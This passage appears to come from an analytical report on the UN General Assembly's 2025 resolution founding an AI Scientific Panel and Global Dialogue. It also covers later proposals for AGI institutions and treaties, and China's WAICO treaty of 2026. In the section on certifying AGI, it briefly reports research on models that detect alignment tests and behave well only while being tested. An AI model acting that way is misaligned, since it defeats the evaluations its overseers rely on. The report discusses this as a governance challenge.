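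Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the Panel from technology companies, but the rule on conflicts of interest changed from draft to draft. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests, Rev 2 only encouraged them to, and Rev 3 restored the requirement and extended it to members throughout their terms. Rev 3 also added the rule that UN employees cannot serve on the Panel. No draft barred employees of AI companies, so they can serve. ICC had argued for including them because much of the expertise is in the private sector.

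### Money, staff and the military exclusion

Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have set up a secretariat drawing on three named bodies, the UN's new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. In Rev 2, negotiators removed the names and added "within existing resources". Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for donors and tasks, and that governments were unwilling to give the work to the digital office. The governments turned to a UN-wide working group on AI. The change made little practical difference. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the digital office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

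The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provided for the Panel's publications to appear in all six official UN languages, with short summaries. The adopted resolution does not mention translation. Tighter funding probably also explains this smaller loss.

The exclusion of military AI became firmer with each revision. Rev 2 only described the Compact as applying to the non-military domain. Rev 3 stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" military development or use, a phrase copied from the Chinese-led resolution of July 2024. Rev 4 extended this exclusion to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept that wording.

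Global Partners Digital warned that the military exclusion might rule out many systems with both civilian and military uses. But the wording excludes only AI "for military purposes", not every system that an army might buy. The Panel can assess a commercial model that identifies vehicles in satellite images, including its errors and biases, but not how well the model picks targets. The exclusion also does not obviously prevent the Panel from studying whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen, since terrorists are not a military. Cases involving evidence that only armed forces hold will be harder.

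On 17 July the two ambassadors tried to close the talks. Their *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (Chan Valverde, 2025) placed Rev 4 under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision followed on 1 August, so at least one government almost certainly objected. The Assembly's president submitted the final draft, and the Assembly adopted it on 26 August.

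### The adopted text, paragraph by paragraph

**Paragraphs 1 to 3** concern the Panel. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The zero draft would have let them serve a second term, but the final text leaves this open. The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may form working groups and consult outside experts. Its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The ambassadors' first paper would also have had it issue "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies and do its own research on gaps in countries' AI skills and resources.

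The Panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It could report, for example, that independent testing before release catches a certain share of dangerous faults, and estimate the cost, but it could not tell governments to make testing compulsory. The distinction is sometimes slight, because a clear enough finding implies a policy, but any government that dislikes a report can readily object that it is prescriptive.

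The sentence on the annual report also mentions "thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read literally, it makes these briefs part of the annual report, but the UN and Oweke both treat them as separate publications. The difference matters because a separate brief is the Panel's only way to issue findings between annual reports.

The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly can reject the list, but the resolution provides no way for it to substitute its own names. The Assembly made the first appointments in February 2026.

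Paragraphs 4 to 7 set up the Dialogue for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which in UN usage means companies, researchers and civil society. Its seven listed subjects include safe AI, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. It meets for up to two days a year alongside other UN events, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The president of the Assembly invites two co-chairs to lead each meeting and write a summary, which nobody has to adopt.

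Paragraph 8 provides for work toward a shared text on governing AI. The provision was strongest in Rev 3 and was then weakened. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that the plan in Rev 3 for an Assembly resolution on AI governance proved contentious. Rev 4 replaced it with negotiations on a declaration. In the adopted version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York, hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priority areas for governing AI. The result feeds into the Compact's review and "further discussions".

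The paragraph does not define a common understanding, which might be a page of agreed points or a paragraph in the review's final document. It sets no rule for deciding when governments have agreed, and it does not oblige the Assembly to adopt the result. Still, it is the only part of the resolution that directs governments towards a shared text on how to govern AI. The consultations are for governments alone, although the co-chairs must take other contributions into account. Global Partners Digital had urged that the Dialogue avoid outcomes negotiated purely by states.

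In **paragraphs 9 to 11**, the Assembly encourages UN agencies to use the two bodies' work when they help countries build AI skills. It asks the Secretary-General for staff "within existing resources and mandates", so money for the new work has to come from budgets meant for other things. It also invites voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, but donors must agree to have their gifts made public. Rev 3 introduced that condition.

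Under paragraph 12 of Rev 2, the two bodies "shall be reviewed" as part of the Compact's review, in the session that opens in September 2027. The adopted text says only that the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" then. The resolution contains no expiry date, so the natural reading is that both bodies continue if the Assembly does nothing. A government that wanted to close them could argue that the word "continuation" implies a need for renewal, but the argument is weak. The first Panel members' terms run until early 2029, well past the start of the review.

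### Which power founded the two bodies

The Assembly founded the Panel in August 2025 with the word "Establishes" in resolution 79/325. In the preamble, the Assembly states that it had already "decided to establish" the Panel in the Compact, but this overstates what happened in September 2024. Governments then committed themselves to establish the Panel, which had no members and whose size and method of appointment had not been decided. If the 2025 talks had failed, governments would not have kept their commitment, but no state would have broken the law.

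Article 22 gave the Assembly the power to create the Panel, which serves the Assembly's functions of discussion and study under Articles 10 and 13. The Assembly dealt with the resolution under "Strengthening of the United Nations system", an agenda item about the UN's own machinery, which supports this reading. The Panel also passes the two-step test drawn from the Court's opinions. Studying a technology is within the Assembly's functions, and the Panel works from existing research, so it needs no right to enter laboratories or data centres.

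The Panel is a subsidiary organ, although it is not called one. The Assembly created it, appoints its members, hears its reports and can change its mandate. A body's legal character depends on how it came about and what it does, and the Assembly has created many organs without labelling them. This holds even though Rev 1 called the abandoned Plenary on AI a subsidiary organ, from which a lawyer might infer that the drafters saw the Panel differently. The UN calls the Panel a "standing United Nations mechanism", which has no settled legal meaning.

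The classification's one practical use is to give the Panel some rules of procedure. Oweke points out that the resolution neither provides any nor explains how the Panel should get them. If the Panel is a subsidiary organ, Rule 161 applies the rules for the Assembly's committees by default. Those rules cover matters such as quorums and voting, but not how to review a scientific draft or handle a member's conflict of interest, so most of Oweke's criticism stands.

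The Dialogue is harder to classify. It has no members or permanent officers, and each meeting has new co-chairs. It looks more like a recurring conference, and the Assembly had called conferences long before 2025, including the one that produced the law of the sea convention. Whether one describes it as an organ that exists for two days a year or as a standing instruction to hold a meeting, it is within the Assembly's powers, and the Assembly could end it by the same kind of vote.

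The resolution provided no new money, so it also avoided a budget decision, which would have needed a two-thirds majority. That requirement would have mattered only if a government had forced a vote.

Neither the AI resolution of March 2024 nor the Compact added any legal authority for creating the two bodies. The resolution's influence appears in the Dialogue's agenda, which lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI first. The resolution had also shown that governments could agree about AI at the UN if they left out weapons. Without the Compact, there would have been no talks on creating the bodies.

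### Early assessments of the design

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements a "symbolic triumph" but "mostly powerless", because neither body can enforce anything. This is accurate, but the weakness comes more from the limits of the Assembly's powers than from the drafting. Chatham House still hoped for new non-binding norms and preferred imperfect cooperation to none.

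It also doubted that institutions like these could warn of a looming AI catastrophe and broker a response. Here the drafters did have a choice, since they could have kept the early warnings in the February paper or the incident reports that the advisory body had proposed, neither of which needed a treaty. The UN nevertheless describes the Panel as an "early-warning system", a role that now depends on how the members use their thematic briefs.

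Mishra and Manger (2025) were more favourable in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praising the resolution for its explicit mandates, timelines and outputs. Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity. Oweke later called the resolution vague and blamed political expediency. The two judgements concern different parts of the text. The resolution specifies the number of experts and the length and location of the meetings, but it gives almost no detail on how the experts should work, which is where developing and richer countries had disagreed most.

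Mishra and Manger thought the greatest gain was that more than 100 countries left out of earlier efforts would now take part on an equal footing. Civil society groups responded to the zero draft in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, objecting to a "government-centric approach" that departed from 20 years of more open UN practice on digital policy. Mishra and Manger agreed that civil society had played only a limited role. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds the same pattern across international work on AI, with many groups taking part but states keeping the decisive say over agendas and texts. This is hard to avoid in the Assembly, where only states vote, but they could have given outside groups more than two sessions in the drafting.

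Both assessments of September 2025 treated funding as a serious threat. Mishra and Manger noted that the digital office had secured only a few posts and relied heavily on voluntary funds while the UN was cutting staff. Chatham House reported concern that technology firms might supply some of those funds. The resolution makes gifts public, but it does not limit their size or stop an AI developer from helping to pay for the Panel that assesses its products. Mishra and Manger wanted clear and consistent criteria for vetting donors. The Secretary-General could adopt such criteria without returning to the Assembly, but stricter vetting might leave the two bodies with less money.

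## Proposals for further institutions, 2023 to 2026

The two bodies the Assembly created in August 2025 can study and discuss AI, but they cannot inspect companies or give orders to governments. Since 2023, people have proposed institutions that would do more. Some want the Assembly to act by itself, for example by holding a special session or commissioning a study. Others want it to start treaty talks, and a few have drafted treaties that would barely involve the UN.

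### The former presidents' report on AGI

The proposals most directly addressed to the General Assembly came from experts convened by its former presidents. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), which dates from 1992, is an association of people who have held the one-year presidency. It is not a UN organ and has no vote in the Assembly, but it has access to the sitting president, who gave the main speech at its meeting in Bratislava in April 2025. Fourteen former presidents attended, according to a United Nations record.

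At an earlier meeting, in Seoul in 2024, the former presidents had called for advice on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. They thought earlier UN work, including the two AI resolutions of 2024, had dealt mainly with narrower systems. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reprints their instructions to build on that work without repeating it and to stress the urgency of the subject.

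Jerome Glenn, who heads a futures research network called the Millennium Project, chaired the nine-member group. Its other members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. Bengio later became a co-chair of the UN's scientific Panel. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the group submitted its report to the Assembly's president and released it on 28 May 2025. The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue three months later.

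The group's main argument was about timing. In UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch edition of the report, all nine members agreed that AGI might well arrive within the decade. Governments would need years to build institutions, while competition was pushing companies to put speed ahead of safety. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it. The group also warned of new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and banks, and extreme concentrations of wealth and power.

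The timing argument is strong, because even the IAEA, one of the quicker treaty organisations, took nearly three years to open after the Assembly called for it. The group's case for the UN to lead was weaker. It wrote that only the UN seemed well placed, since every country must have a part in the process. That is a good reason to hold the discussion in the Assembly, but it does not show that the Assembly could restrain a race among a few companies in a few countries.

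The lack of an agreed definition of AGI is also a problem. Delegates can hold a useful debate without one, but a treaty or certificate has to specify which systems it covers. The former presidents' instructions said that AGI "does not exist yet" and would be able to edit its own code. A year after the group reported, Glenn told the former presidents that some people thought an early form of AGI had already arrived, and he treated self-improvement as a later stage (slides, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*).

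### What the group asked the Assembly to consider

The group asked for a session of the Assembly devoted to AGI, with four items for it to consider.

The first item was a Global AGI Observatory, which would track research relevant to AGI and give governments "early warnings on AI security". It would draw on the planned scientific Panel and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. The group presented the observatory as support for the Panel, but their roles overlap, and an early plan for the Panel also included warnings.

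Whether the UN still needs an observatory depends partly on what the Panel chooses to study. In May 2026 Glenn quoted Bengio as regretting that the Panel had no working group on AGI and that its members worried much more about current harms. Some members resisted discussing a loss of human control, which they considered hypothetical. By September the Panel had published a brief on that risk. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that the brief warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The Panel can therefore do some of this work, but an observatory with a mandate for AGI would have to do it every year, whatever its members preferred.

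The second item was an international system of best practices and certification for "secure and trustworthy" AGI. The published text does not describe how this would work and, apparently by mistake, only repeats an earlier sentence about preparing for AGI's benefits and risks. In a later set of slides, Glenn explained that it would certify the security, development and use of AGI, and verify that an AGI system is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive (Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*).

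Nobody yet knows how to verify all of that, though certifying a company's security practices would be feasible much sooner than certifying a model's good intentions. An inspector can check whether a company guards its model files properly, much as auditors check a bank's computer security. Testing for deception is harder, because a capable model may detect the test and behave well only while it lasts. The group cited research showing that one model often detected when researchers were testing its alignment.

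Third, the group proposed a UN Framework Convention on AGI. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. The AGI convention would sort systems into tiers by risk. Lower tiers might need only common standards or licences, while governments might confine riskier work to joint research facilities. The convention would also set "red lines or tripwires", meaning things that nobody may build and warning signs that trigger a response.

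This design lets governments join before settling the hardest questions, but it also lets them put those questions off, as happened with limits on emissions. The group expected AGI within about five years, so it had less reason than the climate negotiators to leave the main duties for later.

The fourth item was a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, preferably on a fast schedule. The group mentioned the IAEA as a model but thought AGI far more complicated to govern than nuclear energy, and it asked only for a study. Its conclusion, however, counted a dedicated agency among the parts of its plan, even though the study was supposed to find out whether such an agency could work. The conclusion also said that the whole framework must be enforceable.

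### The calls for a special session

Glenn and his allies began asking for a special session before the group existed. On 9 September 2024, 230 people signed a letter to the Assembly's incoming president, Philémon Yang, published as The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024). The signatories also wanted a resolution to create a "committee of the willing" that would draft a convention on AI, which could lead to a specialised agency. According to Angelica's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024), the convention would have one section on narrow AI and another on AGI.

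This plan was legally sensible, but "committee of the willing" is not a UN term. The Assembly usually opens such committees to every member, so unwilling governments could also take part, as opponents of the cybercrime convention did.

Supporters of the group's report kept campaigning after its publication. During the Assembly's opening weeks in September 2025, Glenn discussed with former presidents how to carry out the recommendations (Glenn, *Mini Trip Report*, 2025). The former presidents also raised the report at a dinner for Yang's successor, Annalena Baerbock. That November, in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn compared AGI with the nuclear arms race, in which shared fear had led rivals to agree on limits. The comparison supports the case for an agreement more than the case for a special session, since Washington and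 Moscow negotiated most of their arms limits directly.

On 16 March 2026 more than thirty people from universities, research institutes and campaign groups signed another appeal, the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. They also addressed it to the Secretary-General and the Panel's co-chairs. They welcomed the Panel but complained that its terms of reference did not reflect the urgency of AGI, and that its first results would take a full year, by which time AI would have advanced by several generations.

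No recipient of the letter can call a special session alone. Under Article 20 of the Charter, the Secretary-General convenes one at the request of the Security Council or of a majority of UN members, now 97 states. Any government can start the process by asking the Secretary-General to poll the others. The Assembly can also schedule a special session by resolution, as it has done on subjects such as drugs and corruption. By May 2026 Glenn had listed a request from member states among the next steps for the former presidents to discuss.

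The Club of Rome's press release for the letter, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), also uses "emergency" loosely. The signatories asked only for a special session, whereas an emergency special session is a separate UN procedure for threats to peace on which the Security Council has failed to act.

A special session would give delegates several days of attention from ministers and a deadline for producing a text. It would not be an institution or give the Assembly new powers, and delegates could adopt the same resolutions at an ordinary meeting. In 2025 the AGI group argued that a special session would also fulfil the Pact for the Future's promise of a global dialogue on AI. That argument became much weaker in August that year, when the Assembly set up the Dialogue for that purpose.

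### An atomic agency for AI

In June 2023 Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, because the IAEA combines expert knowledge with some regulatory powers. He added that only member states could create it. The next month he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body, and he named the IAEA, the civil aviation agency and the climate panel as possible models. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation agency sets technical standards and the climate panel reviews research, so Guterres was backing a new body without yet deciding what it would do.

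By November Guterres was concentrating on the process. At the British government's AI safety summit, he called for "sustained and structured" conversation and for global oversight based on the Charter and human rights (Global Issues' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023)). His advisory body, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, then decided against an agency for the time being. Its members may not have been unanimous, because it described its report as a majority consensus and did not expect them to endorse every point.

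In 2021, before Guterres took up the idea, Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, described a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would promote beneficial uses of AI and help governments enforce a few global "red lines". He based this bargain on the IAEA, which helps countries with nuclear energy if they accept limits on its use. States would do most of the regulating, and the agency would coordinate them. Making the red lines binding would still require a treaty. In 2025 Chesterman judged that such an agency lacked the necessary political support.

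Christoph (2024) proposed a body specifically for AGI in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a report for the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The IAIGO would be a treaty organisation under UN auspices. Christoph took lessons from the IAEA, the European physics laboratory CERN and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. CERN is the least obvious choice because it does research and has no regulatory role. Governments might accept an agency more readily if joining gave them a share in its research, but the agency would then be building the technology it regulates.

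The atomic model remained popular in 2026. Glenn quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting that the world may need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI. In September a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

The events of that month support Chesterman's judgement. According to Borenstein, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, at a Security Council meeting on the most advanced AI models, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*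 (2026) reports that China took the opposite position. It also describes a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents, so Washington will negotiate with Beijing about specific dangers even though it opposes a standing authority over its companies.

### Treaties with their own inspectors

Other writers have started with the powers they think a regulator needs and designed a treaty to grant them. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a campaign group in London, proposed an International AI Safety Commission that would limit the computing power developers may use to train a model. The proposed treaty would also create a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. The tribunal would need a treaty because it would have authority over the states that joined.

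In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligence to be fatal to humanity, drafted a more far-reaching agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence. Members would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how they were used. The institute acknowledged that the political will for this did not yet exist. The plan could proceed largely without the Assembly, because it starts with the two governments that matter most and adds others later.

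Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models, security and internal management to audits. National AI safety institutes, which several governments have already set up, would oversee the audits as a network and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because governments would accept a halt only if the danger became serious enough, which is a smaller commitment than an immediate ban.

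That makes the agreement easier to sign, but the institutes would later have to agree that a model was too dangerous while its developer, and perhaps its government, insisted that it was not. A rule that triggered the pause automatically after a failed test would reduce the pressure on them, if the governments could agree on the test in advance.

According to Glenn, the Future of Life Institute has also been working on a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, led by José Jaime Villalobos, formerly a member of the AGI group. Other campaigners have focused on rules without specifying an institution. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025)). The Assembly could declare red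 lines quickly if governments agreed on them, and this could prepare the way for a treaty, as the 1963 declaration on outer space did.

### Guterres's proposal of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before leaving office, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He spoke at the end of an AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted governments to finish it within a year and to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

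He named no institution to run the framework and did not say whether it should be binding. Much of it could be voluntary. The Assembly could adopt a common testing method and an incident reporting form that governments could choose to use. Independent oversight of advanced models would require far more, because the overseers would need access to models that companies keep private. A year is probably long enough for a voluntary text, but in the earlier cases even a treaty with few obligations took longer.

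Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help poorer countries test and use AI. Participants at the summit suggested regional pools of AI chips that these countries could share. The Assembly could create the fund by resolution, but governments, companies and foundations would have to put money into it.

When asked, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and said that it should be a condition of the sale. She also thought that an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. Neither idea needs a new institution, because a government can put the first into a contract and the second into its own law. A small country may struggle to get a large company to accept either, but several small countries that insisted on the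 same terms would have more bargaining power.

### The case against a new agency

Nabil has argued that governments should update the UN bodies they already have. Many of these bodies have authority that a new agency would lack for years. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for aviation under a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The International Maritime Organization does much the same for shipping, and the World Health Organization published guidance on the ethics of AI in health in 2021. All three have working relationships with national regulators and staff who understand the industries concerned.

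A related worry is that no single agency could cover so many fields. Doctors and medical regulators know how to test whether an AI system misses tumours on X-rays, but they have no particular skill in testing whether one that helps to fly an aircraft misreads its sensors. An agency for all of AI would have to duplicate such specialist knowledge or defer to the bodies that have it. It might also give governments a second forum in which to reopen arguments they had lost in those bodies.

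This is a good argument against making one agency responsible for every use of AI. It is weaker against an agency for the most advanced general models, because the same model may be used in a hospital, an airline and a bank. The health and aviation agencies can each set rules for its use in their own field, but neither is responsible for checking how the developer trained it or whether it might help someone build a weapon. If that is the gap, a small specialised body would fill it better than expanding a dozen existing mandates.

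Updating an existing specialised agency can also require its members' consent. If the agency's treaty does not cover the new work, they have to amend it, which can take as long as negotiating a new treaty.

Opponents also doubt that anybody could control AI in this way. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thought an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). He is right about finished models, since anyone can copy the files of an open model and run them almost anywhere. Training a leading model, however, takes large buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. An agency could therefore monitor training much more easily than use, which is why most of the treaty drafts concentrate on training.

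The United States objects on sovereignty grounds to an international body having a say over AI that American companies build. No design can fully answer this objection, because the agency would need the power to overrule governments to do the main job its supporters want done. Supporters can reply only that governments have accepted limits on their sovereignty before, when they feared the alternative more.

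### The proposals sorted

The table applies the two-step test drawn from the Court's opinions to each proposal.

| Proposal | Within the Assembly's functions? | What only consenting states can give | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special session on AGI | Yes | Nothing beyond their votes | Resolution alone |
| Study of an AGI agency | Yes | Nothing, unless it needs secret information | Resolution alone |
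| Global AGI Observatory | Yes, as study | Data that companies and governments keep secret | Resolution alone, if it uses public sources |
| Fund for AI capacity-building | Yes | Voluntary money | Resolution alone |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, as advice | Compulsory testing and access to models | Voluntary parts by resolution; oversight by treaty |
| Certification of AGI | Yes, for developers who volunteer | A duty to get a certificate before releasing a system | Started by resolution, completed by treaty |
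| Framework convention on AGI | Yes, to negotiate it | Ratification | Started by resolution, completed by treaty |
| Agency on the IAEA model, such as the IAIGO | Yes, to negotiate it | Rights of inspection, compulsory dues | Started by resolution, completed by treaty |
| Treaty with power to pause or limit training | Yes, to negotiate it | Authority over developers | Started by resolution, completed by treaty |
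| Coalition led by the United States and China | Only to recommend it | The whole agreement | Outside the Assembly's reach |
| New treaty powers for existing specialised agencies | Only to recommend them | Consent of each agency's own members | Outside the Assembly's reach |
| "Kill switch" as a condition of sale | Only to recommend it | National law or a contract | Outside the Assembly's reach |

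Governments could also negotiate any of the treaties without the Assembly, as the IAEA's founders did at first. "Outside the Assembly's reach" means that the Assembly could urge others to act but could not take the decisive step itself. The observatory and the certification system could start small under a resolution and gain stronger powers later if states agreed.

### A body to inspect large data centres

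If the Assembly voted in 2027 to create an office to inspect data centres where companies train the largest AI models, the resolution could take effect that day. The Assembly could appoint a director, define the office's tasks and ask for a yearly report. It could pay for the staff from the UN budget or rely on donors.

The office could begin by making a register from public sources, such as planning permits, electricity contracts and commercial satellite photographs, and use it to estimate roughly how much computing each site could do. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations if it ran at 40% of capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If governments had asked developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the office would know that this site could exceed the threshold.

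It would not know whether the site had done so, because the operator might have used the same chips during those 90 days to answer customers' questions, and the two uses can look much alike from outside. To find out, inspectors would need permission to examine the operator's records or attach monitoring equipment to its machines.

The resolution could not give inspectors permission to enter a company's building. UN officials have legal immunity for their official acts in countries that have joined the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, but this does not give them a right to enter private buildings. The inspectors would need the government's permission to enter the country and the company's permission to enter the building. If the company refused, the government would need a national law to compel it, and without one might be unable to keep its promise to allow the inspection.

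A government could consent to inspections in several ways. It might invite inspectors for one visit, perhaps after an accident, and set conditions to protect trade secrets, or it might sign a standing agreement for particular sites, as the five recognised nuclear powers have done with the IAEA for some of their civilian plants. Either arrangement could start soon, but the government would choose what to show and could usually end the visits. Only a treaty could oblige every member to declare its large data centres, admit inspectors at short notice and accept a penalty for refusing.

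The treaty's members could, with the Assembly's agreement, give the job to the existing UN office instead of creating a second inspectorate. The cybercrime convention similarly relies on the UN Office on Drugs and Crime for its staff. The inspectors would then have rights in countries that had joined the treaty but would still depend on invitations everywhere else.

Which countries consented would matter more than how many. At Bridgetown, Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, allAfrica reported. If the other 191 UN members opened their data centres to inspectors and those two did not, the office would miss most of what it was meant to monitor. It could still write an inspection manual, train its staff and practise at sites in willing countries, so that a team would be ready if either of the two asked for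 a visit.

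## The AI organisation founded by treaty in Shanghai, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 governments signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organisation, invited the signatories and offered to host the headquarters. The General Assembly had not called for it, and the treaty did not need the Assembly's approval. WAICO has the legal form that supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want, but it has almost none of the powers they want such a body to have.

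### From proposal to signature

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) traces the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese policy statement of 2023. That statement stressed national sovereignty and described AI as a public good to be developed under the UN framework. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, dates the proposal to 26 July 2025, exactly a month before the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue.

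President Xi Jinping promoted the plan at a summit of Pacific-rim leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the government was stepping up its preparations by June 2026. The signing came ten days short of a year after Li's speech, whereas the IAEA's founders took nearly three years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a signed statute. The IAEA's founders had to bring in both the United States and the Soviet Union, while China went ahead without the United States.

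Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

Most of the signatories are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC lists only Belarus, Serbia and Georgia under Europe. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 37. India did not join either, which Ludovika, a Hungarian publication, attributes partly to Pakistan's membership. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half the world's land and population. The population share looks closer to two fifths, and China alone accounts for a large part of that.

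### Signed but not yet in force

Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The published decision is a single sentence and attaches no reservation. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first country to ratify. In mid-November its ratification was still the only one on record, so two more were needed.

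Official statements described WAICO as further along than it legally was. Xi announced its establishment the day after the signing and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, already counted 29 "member states", though legally they were signatories. A government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet owe dues or have a vote. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) more cautiously described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational.

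WAICO's treaty needs three states to enter into force, which is a very low threshold. UNIDO's constitution needed 80 and the cybercrime convention needs 40. The low number spares China a long wait, but WAICO could open with only three members.

### Purposes, organs and money

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the main articles of the agreement. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

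- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all
- to widen international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI
- to narrow the gap in access to AI technologies and services
- to address the risks of AI together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" systems.

The last purpose nearly repeats the Assembly's phrase from March 2024. The second resembles the demand for a "non-discriminatory business environment" in the resolution China sponsored in July 2024. None of the four mentions human rights. Ludovika found no mention of them in the public statements about WAICO either, apart from references to safe use that would have to be read broadly to cover human rights.

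Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to match countries that need AI products or skills with countries that can supply them, help members build capacity, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It is also to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The remaining functions are to promote global governance of AI, including convergence with the UN process, and to cooperate with other international organisations.

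Articles 5 and 6 create two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary once a year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can set up subsidiary bodies and admit non-member states and other organisations as observers. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, presumably leaving them to the Council's rules of procedure.

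Members pay annual dues under Article 9. The Council sets the scale using the membership classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's agency for mail. There are ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Magliveras could see no clear reason for the choice, but one practical advantage is that nearly every government already has a postal class, so the Council does not have to negotiate a scale from scratch.

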